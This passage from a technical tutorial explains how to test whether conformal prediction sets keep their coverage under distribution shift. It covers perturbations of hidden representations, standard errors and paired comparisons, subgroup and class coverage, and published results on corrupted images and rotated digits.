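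Li, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, vary them at random. Their method, DSU, computes a channel's mean μ and standard deviation σ for each image. It then computes how much these two numbers vary across the images in a batch, as standard deviations Σ_μ and Σ_σ. The perturbation of the channel is

δ = ε₁(Σ_σ/σ)(h − μ) + ε₂Σ_μ,

where ε₁ and ε₂ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The first term stretches or shrinks the channel's values around their mean, and the second moves the mean. Channels that vary a lot between real images get large perturbations and stable channels get small ones.

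The scaling made a big difference when the group trained networks on three of four picture styles (photographs, cartoons, sketches and art paintings) and tested them on the fourth. Average accuracy was 79.0% without perturbation, 84.1% with DSU, and 76.9% with unscaled shifts, which were drawn from a standard normal distribution for every channel. On a second task, labelling street scenes, the unscaled shifts helped slightly, but less than DSU.

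Shu, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Encoding Robustness to Image Style via Adversarial Feature Perturbations*, look for the most damaging statistics. Their method, AdvBN, uses

δ = (a − 1)(h − μ) + (b − 1)μ,

where μ is the channel's mean over a batch, and every image in the batch gets the same multipliers a and b. A step-by-step search chooses the multipliers that most increase the network's loss on the true labels, while keeping both within ε of 1. The main setting is ε = 1.1, so a and b can range from −0.1 to 2.1. The search can double a channel's contrast, remove it, or even slightly invert it.

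DSU and AdvBN are both training methods. DSU switches its perturbation off at test time, and AdvBN uses its perturbed representations to fine-tune the later layers. But Shu and colleagues also built a test set by perturbing the representations of all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and turning them back into images with a decoder. They ran several classifiers on the results. A standard network's accuracy was 76.1% on the original photographs, 45.8% on images decoded without perturbation, and 1.6% on the perturbed images. The decoder alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points.

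A coverage test with such images should therefore calibrate on decoded but unperturbed images, so that the perturbation is the only difference. It should also use a milder setting, because a classifier that is right 1.6% of the time can probably keep 90% coverage only by returning hundreds of labels.

### Random multipliers

In *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022) multiply each hidden unit by a random number z, which shifts the activations h by δ = h ∘ (z − 1), where ∘ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Large activations move the most, and an activation of zero doesn't move. The network learns the distribution of the multipliers during training and averages its predictions over 30 draws.

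They argue that these multipliers act as hidden corruptions of the input:

1. Corrupting an input, for example by adding noise to a photograph, shifts the output of every layer.
2. The random multipliers shift those outputs too, and training teaches the network to give the right label anyway.
3. If the shift from a real corruption lies within the range of shifts that the multipliers produce, the network should also give the right label for the corrupted input.

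As an illustration, they trained two networks on small photographs in ten classes, with initial standard deviations of about 0.16 and 0.32 for the multipliers. They then plotted the last layer's output for one photograph under 95 real corruptions. The range of outputs produced by each network's multipliers included most of the mild corruptions, but only the range from the network that started at 0.32 included many of the severe ones. The plot reduces the outputs to two dimensions, though, so points that coincide in it may be far apart in the other dimensions.

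Trinh and colleagues also search for the input corruption that matches a given draw of multipliers. They look for an altered image x′ that minimises

½‖f_z(x) − f̄(x′)‖² + (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖²,

where f_z is the network with that draw and f̄ is its average over draws. A smaller λ permits a larger change to the image. The search will always return some image, but it may not look like anything a camera could produce, and they note that it resembles the usual way of constructing adversarial examples. It also matches only the network's final output. An image could match there and still differ from the perturbed state in every earlier layer.

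### Steps along a gradient

The methods so far are for training or for better predictions. Two groups instead perturb language models to find out which of their outputs are unreliable. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) take the last hidden state before each token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's answer. They move it in the direction that most quickly makes that token less likely:

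δ = s · ∇L/‖∇L‖, with L = −log p(token | h).

The step size s takes the values 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20. A small classifier uses the changes in the output across these steps to estimate the probability that the answer is correct. Over four language models, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) by about 55% compared with the strongest earlier method.

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with weight vectors w₁ and w₂, and the model produced the first with probability p. The gradient is then (1 − p)(w₂ − w₁). Dividing it by its length removes the factor 1 − p, so the step δ is the same size however confident the model was. The direction of δ depends on the token the model produced, not on the correct one. If the model was wrong, the step moves it towards the right answer, and coverage could go up.

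In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer. One version runs the model 20 times with Gaussian noise (σ = 0.001) added to the embeddings and scores each token by the variance of its log probability across runs. They approximate the chance that the noise lowers a token's log probability by at least c as Φ(−c/s), where s² is that variance. The logit example used the same calculation, with c = 2 and s = 1 or 2.

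The other version moves every coordinate by 0.0001 in whichever direction lowers the probability of the whole response. This step is about a tenth as long as the random noise. Yet for all three models, on both maths and logic problems, the top 10% of flagged steps included the first wrong step in a faulty solution more often than with random noise, by 2 to 9 percentage points. The scores rank positions within one response, and Wen and colleagues say they are not calibrated probabilities of error.

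The experiments with these methods measure accuracy, overlap of outlines, probability calibration or success at finding errors, but not the coverage of prediction sets or intervals. The claims about coverage below therefore rest on calculation and argument.

### From training method to coverage test

During training, the network adapts to the perturbation. In a test, the tester keeps the weights and threshold fixed, as when altering inputs, and perturbs only the representations of the test cases. Each method also needs its own changes for testing.

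| Perturbation | Severity setting | Change needed for a coverage test |
|---|---|---|
| Noise at a bottleneck | σ | Score each noisy output separately instead of merging them into one outline |
| Random channel statistics | A factor multiplying Σ_μ and Σ_σ | Leave the perturbation on at test time, and compute Σ_μ and Σ_σ once from the calibration set |
| Adversarial channel statistics | ε and the number of search steps | Attack the finished network, and report a worst case, since the search uses the true labels |
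| Random multipliers | Standard deviation of z | Add multipliers beyond those the network already averages over |
| Step along a loss gradient | Step size | Build prediction sets from the perturbed probabilities, and report cases where the model was wrong separately |
| Noise or steps in embeddings | σ or the step per coordinate | Score the answers instead of the sensitivity of single tokens, and probably use larger perturbations |

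To check for programming errors, the tester can perturb the calibration cases with the same random procedure as the test cases. The two sets are then exchangeable again, so coverage should return to about 90%. If it doesn't, the code has a mistake.

The tester also has to decide whether to use one δ for all cases or draw a separate one for each. A new blood-test machine would affect every patient in much the same way, so a single δ imitates it better. Separate draws are more like random faults. Suppose the errors in the predicted stays are normal, the intervals have 90% coverage, and w · δ has the same standard deviation as the errors. Separate draws then match the earlier example of noise that raises the error by 41%, so coverage is again 75.5%.

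When all patients share one draw and the simulation is repeated many times, average coverage is also 75.5%, but it varies widely between simulated hospitals. Coverage is above 82% in half of them and below 37% in about one in 22. The tester should report the spread over draws as well as the mean. Reusing 1,000 patients across ten draws also doesn't produce 10,000 independent cases.

### Choosing the layer and the severity

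The raw size of δ is not a reliable way to compare perturbations across networks. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten changes no predictions. Noise with σ = 0.35 between the two layers would then have a tenth of its former effect. Perturbations that scale with the activations, such as random multipliers or DSU's scaled shifts, avoid this problem, but comparing layers or models still requires a common scale such as lost accuracy.

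What δ represents depends on the layer where it is applied. Early layers mostly record edges, colours and textures, while late layers record features closer to the answer. Shu and colleagues tried AdvBN after three different stages of a network, and it helped least after the deepest one. They suggest that perturbing such abstract features may produce chaotic representations, or that too few layers were left to train. The first explanation would also be a problem for testers, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

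A perturbation in the wrong place can also have no effect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) added vectors associated with high or low confidence to the activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open language model. This clearly changed the model's stated confidence in its answer when they added the vectors at the line break right after the answer, most of all at layers 21 to 25, but it did nothing at the next token. A tester who tried only that token would have concluded that the stated confidence was very robust, so tests are worth repeating at several layers and positions.

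### Checking that the activations stay plausible

A perturbed representation may be unlike anything the network produces on real data. Kumaran and colleagues argue that their interventions stay within the natural distribution of activations. To check this for a perturbation δ, the tester can compute the cosine similarity between h and h + δ, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and the norm ratio ‖h + δ‖/‖h‖. The tester then computes the same two numbers for pairs of real representations, for example from two scans of one patient, and checks whether the values for the perturbed pairs fall in the same range.

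Suppose h has 512 coordinates of typical size 1, so its norm is about 22.6. Noise of 0.1 per coordinate gives a cosine similarity of about 0.995 and a norm ratio of 1.005, which would probably pass. Noise of 1 per coordinate gives a similarity of 0.71 and a ratio of 1.41, which would probably fail if real pairs are more alike than that.

But these numbers mostly measure the size of the change, not its direction. In the logit example, a step of 3 against w changes the logit from 2 to −1 and flips the prediction. The cosine similarity is 0.991 and the norm ratio is 0.997, so by these measures the step looks almost the same as the harmless noise. The tester should also compare the perturbed logit with the logits of real cases, where −1 may be ordinary but −50 may never occur.

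Adding Gaussian noise to a hidden state h can produce states the model could never reach. For example, if h is the output of a ReLU, it has no negative coordinates, but the noise makes about half of its zeros negative. Adding the noise before the ReLU avoids this.

Researchers can also examine what the perturbed state produces. Shu and colleagues decoded their perturbed representations into images, in which colours faded, a zebra lost its stripes and a dog's fur became smooth. Wen and colleagues let the language model continue writing from perturbed embeddings, and in their examples the text stayed coherent and on topic. Incoherent text would be a clear sign that the perturbed state is unrealistic, but coherent text is weaker evidence that it is realistic, since a model may write normally from a state that no actual prompt would produce.

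### Can a real input produce the perturbed state?

The most basic objection is that a failure in an internal state that no input can produce is not evidence about how the model handles real data. For tables, one can estimate how serious this problem is. If the hospital's records have 20 numerical columns, small changes to a record can move its representation in at most 20 independent directions. If the representation has 512 coordinates, on average at most 20/512, or about 4%, of the squared length of random noise lies in those directions. No small change to the record could cause the rest of the movement.

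The tester can remove that part of the noise, but this requires the derivatives of h with respect to the inputs, and it may then be easier to alter the inputs themselves. Another solution is to use activations from real cases. Kumaran and colleagues replace the activation at one position with the activation from a different question, so the model can certainly produce the new activation. They also swap activations between questions with similar confidence, to measure how much disruption any swap causes. Still, the new activation may never occur in practice with the rest of the original text.

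Some testers will only want to compare methods under artificial noise. This can be informative even if they don't expect that exact noise in practice, just as engineers overload a bridge in a test without expecting that exact load. But the comparison doesn't predict coverage at a new hospital. Predicting that requires measuring how far the simulated shift is from a real one.

### Does the label still apply?

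Suppose a tester takes the model's representation of a handwritten 7 and adds the average representation of a 1 minus the average representation of a 7. The head now receives roughly the input it would get for a 1, so it returns a set containing only 1, and the test records a miss. Whether the miss should count depends on what the perturbation represents. If it represents a bad scanner that makes 7s look like 1s to the network, the digit is still a 7 and the miss is real. If it represents different handwriting, the digit may now be a 1, in which case the prediction is correct.

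Removing from δ any direction that separates the labels keeps δ from changing the true label, but at the last layer it also keeps δ from causing an error. In the logit example, only movement along w affects the prediction, and w is also the direction that separates the two labels.

Changing the colours in a photograph of a dog does not change the correct label, but it may cause later layers to produce the wrong one. A tester can therefore perturb style at an early layer by changing the channel statistics, decode some of the results into images, and have people check the labels as they would for corrupted photographs. This is a good reason to perturb channel statistics at an early layer rather than shift the features at the last layer, at least for images.

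### Untested layers and favoured estimators

A perturbation at layer 10 does not test layers 1 to 9. If a new scanner disrupts the first layer, the test will miss the problem unless δ resembles its effect at layer 10. Wen and colleagues perturb the embeddings, so almost the whole network runs on the altered values. But when only the first layer is perturbed, functions such as ReLU can weaken the shift as it passes through the network, which is partly why Trinh and colleagues put multipliers in every layer. Decoded images solve the problem more fully because a classifier processes them from the first layer to the last.

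Perturbing representations can also distort comparisons between uncertainty estimators. Some estimators measure how far h(x) is from the representations of the training data. Adding random noise to h increases that distance, so the method widens its intervals. Under a real shift, the encoder might map an unusual input close to the training representations, and the intervals would not widen. Conversely, if an estimator uses only earlier layers, the noise leaves its uncertainty unchanged while the predictions get worse, although a real shift might have affected those layers too.

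Trinh and colleagues have some evidence that a test can favour a method designed for the shift it simulates. They used the multipliers from each of their two networks to make corrupted versions of 1,024 test images. Each network did well on its own corruptions and less well on the other's. They call the experiment a proof of concept, and it involves only two versions of one design. They measured the probability given to the correct label rather than coverage, but there is no obvious reason why coverage would behave differently. The same problem arises when the shift is simulated by altering inputs.

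The perturbation can also change the uncertainty estimate directly. Kumaran and colleagues altered the activations when the answer was already in the prompt, so the answer could not change, but the stated confidence still did. Probability calibration can therefore get worse in such a test even though the questions are no harder and the answers no less accurate.

The simplest remedy is to compare only methods that use the same output of the same network, such as two conformal scores computed from the same perturbed probabilities. This excludes comparisons between a single network and a deep ensemble. Each member of an ensemble has its own representation, and coordinate 37 in one network does not correspond to coordinate 37 in another, so the same δ would be a different change in each. To compare them, the tester can decode the perturbed representations into one set of images and give it to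 every method. The decoder should come from a separate network, because otherwise the images will be most damaging to the network that produced them.

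## Measuring coverage on shifted data

The tester keeps the model and its threshold fixed and runs the model on the clean test cases and on every altered copy at every severity. None of these cases may come from the calibration set.

It is worth saving the result for each case, not just the averages. For case i under shift j, the tester records whether the prediction set contained the true answer (Zᵢⱼ = 1 if so, 0 if not), the width of the set, and whether the model's best guess was right. With m test cases, measured coverage under shift j is

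Ĉⱼ = (1/m) Σᵢ Zᵢⱼ.

Mean width and accuracy are averages of the same kind. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses this procedure with a fixed classifier, treating clean images as severity 0 and adding noise at five higher severities.

Coverage alone can be misleading because very large prediction sets achieve it trivially, as *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) notes. Mean set size can also be misleading. A mean of five labels could come from an even mix of one-label and nine-label sets, so *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends plotting a histogram of set sizes.

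The tester should also record the share of empty sets. Some conformal classifiers include every label with a probability above a cutoff. If corrupting an image spreads the probability over many labels, none may reach the cutoff, which leaves the set empty. In *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), 76% of the sets for images with the most severe contrast corruption were empty, and coverage was 5%. These sets contained 0.3 labels on average, which might be mistaken for precision if the share of empty sets were not reported.

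Lost accuracy again serves as the measure of severity. If accuracy barely changed, it is no great achievement for coverage to stay at 90%.

### How much measured coverage varies by chance

If the true coverage is c, the standard error of measured coverage on m independent cases is √(c(1 − c)/m). For c = 0.9 and m = 1,000, this is 0.95 percentage points.

The calibration set adds another error. Conformal prediction promises 90% coverage on average over calibration sets, but a hospital has only one calibration set, and the threshold it gives may be a little too low or too high. The size of this error has an exact distribution:

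1. Let F(t) be the probability that a new clean case has a score of at most t. The true coverage of the threshold q̂ is then C = F(q̂).
2. If the scores are continuous, F converts each one to a number that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Since q̂ is the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, C is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.
3. For C to be very close to a value u, one of the n numbers must be there, k − 1 must be below it and n − k above it. Counting the ways this can happen gives the density n!/((k − 1)!(n − k)!) · uᵏ⁻¹(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

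Without shift, the true coverage C follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution, with mean k/(n + 1) and variance k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)). With n = 500 and α = 0.1, k is 451, so C follows Beta(451, 50), with a mean of 90.02% and a standard deviation of 1.34 points. Even without shift, about 7% of calibration sets would give a true coverage below 88%.

True coverage varies much more when the calibration set is small. Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) calculate in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* that with 30 calibration cases, true coverage is below 85% about 15% of the time. Marques (2023) calculates in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* that it takes 128 calibration cases to be 95% sure that true coverage is within five percentage points of 90%, and 3,448 to be 95% sure that it is within one.

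The variances of the two errors add, so with 500 calibration cases and 1,000 test cases, measured coverage has a standard deviation of √(1.34² + 0.95²), or about 1.6 points. A measurement of 88% on shifted data is weak evidence that the shift lowered coverage, because the same procedure would give 88% or less about 12% of the time with no shift.

A hospital that has already set its threshold wants to know the coverage of that threshold, so it can ignore the calibration error. The only uncertainty comes from the choice of test cases, and a measured coverage of 88% has a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 90%. A researcher who wants to know how the method performs in general also has to allow for the calibration error.

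Developers can also guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a higher threshold. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) gives a rule for choosing it. With 500 calibration scores, using the 462nd smallest instead of the 451st makes true coverage at least 90% for at least 95% of calibration sets. Average coverage on clean data is then 92.2%, so 90% coverage under shift would be a drop even though it still meets the target.

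### Repeated splits

A tester with 1,500 labelled cases can calibrate on a random 500, test on the other 1,000, and repeat this with new random splits. For each split, the tester sets the threshold using the clean copies of the calibration cases and applies it to the altered copies of the test cases. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* recommends at least 100 repeats. These take little compute because each copy needs scoring only once.

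On clean data, the average coverage over many splits approaches 451/501, or 90.02%, for any dataset, because shuffling makes the cases exchangeable. If the average differs, there is a mistake in the code or some scores are tied. On altered data, the average depends on the dataset, and averaging reduces the effect of any one split.

But repeated splits don't add new cases. The usual formula for the standard error of an average over R trials divides by √R, which assumes fresh data in each trial. For 100 splits of the same 1,500 cases, it would give 0.16 points, which is usually far too small. The bootstrap gives a better estimate by repeating the calculation on cases drawn at random with replacement. The tester should draw calibration and test cases separately, so that no case ends up in both.

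### Comparing clean and altered copies

Testing clean and altered copies of the same cases gives a more precise comparison than using separate cases. Let a be the share of cases where the set contains the true answer for the clean copy but not for the altered one, and b the share where the opposite happens. The drop in coverage is a − b, and its standard error is

√((a + b − (a − b)²)/m).

Suppose coverage is 90% on 1,000 clean images and 88% on their altered copies, with 3% of the images covered only in the clean version (a) and 1% only in the altered version (b). The standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, so the two-point drop is more than three standard errors from zero. With two separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 1.40 points and the same drop could easily be chance. Pairing helps because 96% of the images have the same result in both versions and so cancel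 out of the difference.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends paired comparisons for testing two language models on the same questions. Paired comparisons work equally well for two conformal methods, as long as both get the same altered images, including the same random noise.

Pairing also removes most of the calibration error from the measured drop in coverage, because the clean and altered copies share a threshold. In the earlier example, doubling the noise lowered coverage from 90% to 58.9%, a drop of 31.1 points. If the threshold were slightly too high and covered 91.3% of clean cases, it would cover 60.8% of the noisy ones, a drop of 30.5 points. The calibration error would change the two coverages by 1.3 and 1.9 points, but the drop by only 0.6.

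### Many copies of one image

ImageNet-C has 75 altered versions of each photograph, so 1,000 photographs give 75,000 results. Results for the same photograph tend to agree, because an oddly shaped dog may be hard to classify in fog, snow and blur alike. The standard error at 90% coverage is therefore larger than the 0.11 points expected from 75,000 independent results.

If the correlation between the results for two copies of the same photograph is ρ, then with K copies of each photograph the variance of the coverage estimate is 1 + (K − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the results were independent. With K = 75 and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 23.2 and the standard error is 0.53 points, about five times the naive value. The 75,000 results give about the same precision as 3,200 independent ones. Miller gives a real example from reading comprehension, a test with 9,622 questions about only 588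 passages. Accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

The tester can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole images:

1. Draw 1,000 photographs at random with replacement.
2. Include all 75 copies of each photograph drawn, and compute coverage.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and take the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each one together. In a hospital, the tester would resample patients rather than scans, since one patient may have several.

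Resampling photographs doesn't account for the choice of corruptions. Testing more photographs with the same 15 corruptions would not show how the method handles a 16th.

### What the average hides

If coverage is 88% under 14 corruptions and 28% under the 15th, the average is 84%. Readers who see only the average would probably assume a mild problem everywhere, so the tester should also report the worst shift and its coverage.

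Averages over cases can hide failures in the same way, as with the hospital's older patients. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a model that has memorised 90% of the population and fails on everyone else still has 90% coverage.

Measuring coverage separately for easy and hard cases can reveal such failures. Zhou and colleagues estimate each case's difficulty by training a second model to predict whether the first model's best guess is right. Testers can also group cases by the width of their prediction sets. Either way, they should assign the groups using the clean copies. Otherwise an alteration could move a case from the easy group to the hard one, and the groups would contain different cases before and after the shift.

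Coverage by class matters when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose 95% of patients with a certain kind of scan have a benign growth and 5% have cancer. A prediction set containing only "benign" has 95% coverage for these patients, but it misses every cancer. Good coverage at each input therefore doesn't guarantee good coverage for each class.

A common summary is worst-class coverage, which *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) defines as the lowest coverage of any class. With few cases per class, it will almost certainly be low even when true coverage is high. For example, if a test has 1,000 classes with five images each, and true coverage is 90% in every class, about nine classes will have a measured coverage of 40% or less by chance. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under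 Shift?* (2026) leaves class-level results out of its corruption test because it used only 5,000 images, which is too few per class.

Coverage measured on the worst of several groups or shifts has the same bias. The tester can avoid it by finding the worst group in one half of the test cases and measuring that group's coverage in the other half. It also helps to decide before the test how large a shortfall will count as a failure. *SimplexUQ* (2026) allows overall coverage to fall two percentage points below nominal, and reports the worst group's coverage, the largest deviation from nominal in any group, and mean size.

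The tester may not know which groups to check. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict from the inputs whether each prediction set will contain the true answer. If the classifier can identify cases where coverage is above or below 90%, coverage is uneven. Their measure is coverage's average distance from 90%, using the classifier's guess about which side of 90% each case is on. They compute it on cases the classifier wasn't trained on. For the hospital, a classifier that had learned to separate the age groups would give 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points.

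The classifier measure was compared with other measures on simulated data with eight inputs, only one of which affected the spread of the answers. One method produced intervals of constant width, whose coverage was off by 9.8 points on average, and the other produced perfect intervals. With 1,500 test cases, the classifier measure gave 9.1 points for the constant intervals and about zero for the perfect ones. Grouping similar inputs missed the problem, giving 1.6 points for the constant intervals and 1.4 for the perfect ones. Searching for the slice of inputs with the worst coverage gave 74% for the constant intervals and 79% for the perfect ones, which was a false alarm for the perfect intervals. Grouping by width couldn't detect the problem because the faulty intervals all had the same width.

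### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A stricter method would not solve this problem, given the earlier result that conditional coverage can't be guaranteed for continuous inputs without further assumptions. Suppose a tiny region around an input x contains one new case in a million. With 500 calibration cases, there is a 99.95% chance that none falls in this region. The calibration data would then be the same whether the answers in the region were ordinary or enormous.

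A method with the guarantee has to cover the answer in both situations, so its interval at x has to include the enormous answers too. These could be arbitrarily large, so no finite interval is long enough. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) notes that the exceptions are inputs that occur with positive probability, such as "over 65" when age group is the only input, because the calibration set can contain many cases with exactly that value.

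The same argument applies to testing. A test with 1,000 cases can check coverage in a few large groups, but it can't rule out a failure in a region that contains none of those cases.

### Other measures of uncertainty

Coverage is not the only measure that testers report, and a shift can make one measure worse while another stays the same.

Expected calibration error (ECE) shows whether a shift has made the model over- or underconfident in its top label, but it doesn't always detect a loss of coverage. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and a 90% prediction set contains the first two. After a shift, the first label is right 60% of the time and the third is right the other 40%. ECE is zero, but coverage is 60% instead of the intended 90%.

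**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, so lower is better. It gets worse when a model becomes less accurate, even if the model stays well calibrated. For a yes/no question, a model that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09. If a shift lowers both confidence and accuracy to 70%, the score rises to 0.21, although the model is still perfectly calibrated. If accuracy fell to 70% but confidence stayed at 90%, the score would be 0.25, and most of the increase would still come from lost accuracy. Coverage could rise under the same shift if the model's prediction sets now contain both answers.

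**Log-likelihood** is the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. It is far more sensitive to confident mistakes than coverage, which counts every miss equally. A true label given a probability of one in a million lowers the average about 20 times as much as one given 50%. Log-likelihood can therefore show that the misses have become more extreme, but a few terrible predictions can also dominate the average and make a shift look worse than it is for most cases.

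**The area under the ROC curve (AUROC)** for spotting errors is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on how the uncertainties rank, so it can stay high while coverage collapses. Mixing clean and shifted cases can also inflate it. Suppose a model gets 10% of 1,000 clean cases and 50% of 1,000 shifted cases wrong, and gives every clean case the same low uncertainty and every shifted case the same high uncertainty. AUROC is then 0.5 within each set but 0.74 on both together. The tester should therefore compute it separately for each shift.

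**Coverage among accepted cases** applies when the model may abstain. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* gives an example in which the model should reject at most 5% of ordinary inputs, and its prediction sets should contain the true label for 90% of the inputs it accepts. Under shift, this measure shows whether the model rejects the cases it can't handle. Reports should also give the share of cases accepted, because a model that accepts only 200 of 1,000 shifted cases may have 92% coverage on those but leave the other 800 for people to handle.

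An empty conformal set shouldn't automatically count as abstention. In the contrast test from *Predicted Class Correction*, leaving out the empty sets would raise coverage from 5% to about 22%, which is still very poor.

### Reading a results table

The numbers in this table are invented for a classifier with ten animal classes, 90% nominal coverage, 500 calibration photographs and 1,000 test photographs, 200 of them taken at night. "Lost" counts the photographs whose prediction set contained the true label for the clean version but not for the altered one, and "gained" counts the reverse.

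| Shift (invented data) | Accuracy | Coverage | Mean labels | Day coverage | Night coverage | Lost / gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 91.0% | 1.6 | 92.5% | 85.0% | – |
| JPEG compression, severity 3 | 84% | 90.2% | 1.6 | 92.0% | 83.0% | 20 / 12 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | 79% | 88.0% | 1.7 | 92.0% | 72.0% | 35 / 5 |
| Fog, severity 3 | 66% | 90.5% | 3.4 | 91.0% | 88.5% | 48 / 43 |
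| Fog, severity 5 | 22% | 97.0% | 9.6 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 20 / 80 |
| Contrast, severity 5 | 58% | 64.0% | 1.3 | 66.0% | 56.0% | 275 / 5 |

Without a shift, coverage is 91.0%, well within the 1.6-point standard deviation around 90%. Night photographs are already a weak spot at 85.0%.

JPEG compression lowered coverage by 0.8 points, with a paired standard error of 0.57, so the drop could be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed, so this was not a hard test.

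Coverage under Gaussian noise is 88.0%, which alone is not clearly below 90%. But the paired drop of 3.0 points has a standard error of 0.63, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nearly all of the drop comes from the night photographs, where coverage falls by 13 points. A user who works only with daylight photographs could probably ignore it.

Under moderate fog, accuracy falls by 19 points, but the prediction sets grow to 3.4 labels and coverage stays near 90%, as a tester would hope.

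Coverage in the table is highest for heavy fog, but the sets there contain nearly all of the ten labels. Users can learn almost nothing from sets this large except that the model can't determine the right label.

The contrast corruption is the most dangerous of the five shifts. Accuracy falls by 27 points while the prediction sets get smaller, so the model would look more confident to users even though its sets miss the true label 36% of the time. Average coverage over the five shifts is still 85.9%, partly because the oversized sets in heavy fog raise it.

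## What tests on image and regression models have found

### Probability calibration on corrupted images

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues ran what was, to their knowledge, the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under distribution shift. They compared an ordinary network, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles of ten networks and variational inference, along with versions of dropout and variational inference that need less computation because they affect only a network's last layer. Their data included handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), ImageNet, newsgroup posts and 37 million records of online ads. They applied 16 corruptions at five severities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which gave 80 shifted test sets for each.

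These tests measured accuracy and probability calibration, not coverage. Both got worse for every method as the shift became more severe, but much less for some methods than for others. On the worst quarter of the ImageNet test sets, expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 16.4 percentage points for the ordinary network, 12.9 with temperature scaling, 10.9 with dropout and 5.3 for ensembles. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 28.8, 18.0, 17.4 and 11.0. At the median CIFAR-10 test set, dropout (3.4 points) did about as well as the ensembles (3.7), so the ensembles' advantage on CIFAR-10 came mainly from the stronger shifts.

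Temperature scaling corrects a network's overconfidence on clean data and applies the same correction to all later inputs, so it can't adjust when a shift makes the network more overconfident. It made calibration worse on the ad data, where Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories with random ones. Median ECE was 11.3 points with temperature scaling and 9.7 without it.

An ensemble can become less confident under distribution shift because its members often disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose each of ten networks assigns a probability of 95% to one of two labels, "dog" or "wolf". On a clear photograph of a dog, all ten predict "dog", so the average probability for "dog" is 95%. In fog, six predict "dog" and four predict "wolf", so the average for "dog" falls to 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 5 = 59%, even though each network is still 95% confident. If all ten predict "wolf" in the fog, the ensemble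 is as overconfident as any one of them.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better only because they are bigger by doubling the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. This improved neither accuracy nor probability calibration under medium and strong shifts. They also found that an ensemble of five networks gives most of the benefit. The drawback of ensembles is that ten networks need ten times the computation and storage of one.

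The MNIST digits were an exception. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on upright digits but did best by far under strong shifts. However, it was hard to train on larger problems, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that the ranking of methods on MNIST doesn't carry over to other datasets.

### Coverage on digits

Kompa and colleagues measured coverage using the image predictions that Ovadia and colleagues had published. Because both studies evaluate the same trained networks, their shared finding that ensembles rank first on photographs counts as only one piece of evidence.

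All seven methods still had at least the nominal 95% coverage when the digits were rotated by 15 degrees. The ensemble's coverage fell from 99.8% on upright digits to an average of 51.6% over rotations from 15 to 180 degrees, while its prediction sets grew only from 1.04 labels to 2.09. Variational inference's coverage fell from 99.97% to 71.5%, and its sets grew from 1.5 labels to 4.9.

Some of this drop comes from wrong labels in the test, since 6s and 9s look like each other upside down but keep their old labels. But those two digits make up only about a fifth of the images, so they can't account for a drop of 48 points. Rolling the digits sideways, which doesn't turn one digit into another, lowered the ensemble's coverage to a similar 54.2%.

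Most of variational inference's large lead over the ensemble here comes from returning more labels. Suppose a tester added labels at random to the ensemble's sets until they also averaged 4.9 labels. Each missing label would need a 35% chance of being added, so the true label would be added in 35% of the cases where the set lacked it. This would raise coverage from 51.6% to 68.5%, three points below variational inference. For the rolled digits, the same calculation raises the ensemble's coverage to 74.2%, compared with 75.4% for variational inference.

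The larger sets still have some value as a warning. Under variational inference, the size of the sets had a correlation of 0.9 with the size of the translation. A user who saw five labels instead of one or two would know that something was wrong with the images, but not which label was correct.

### Coverage on photographs

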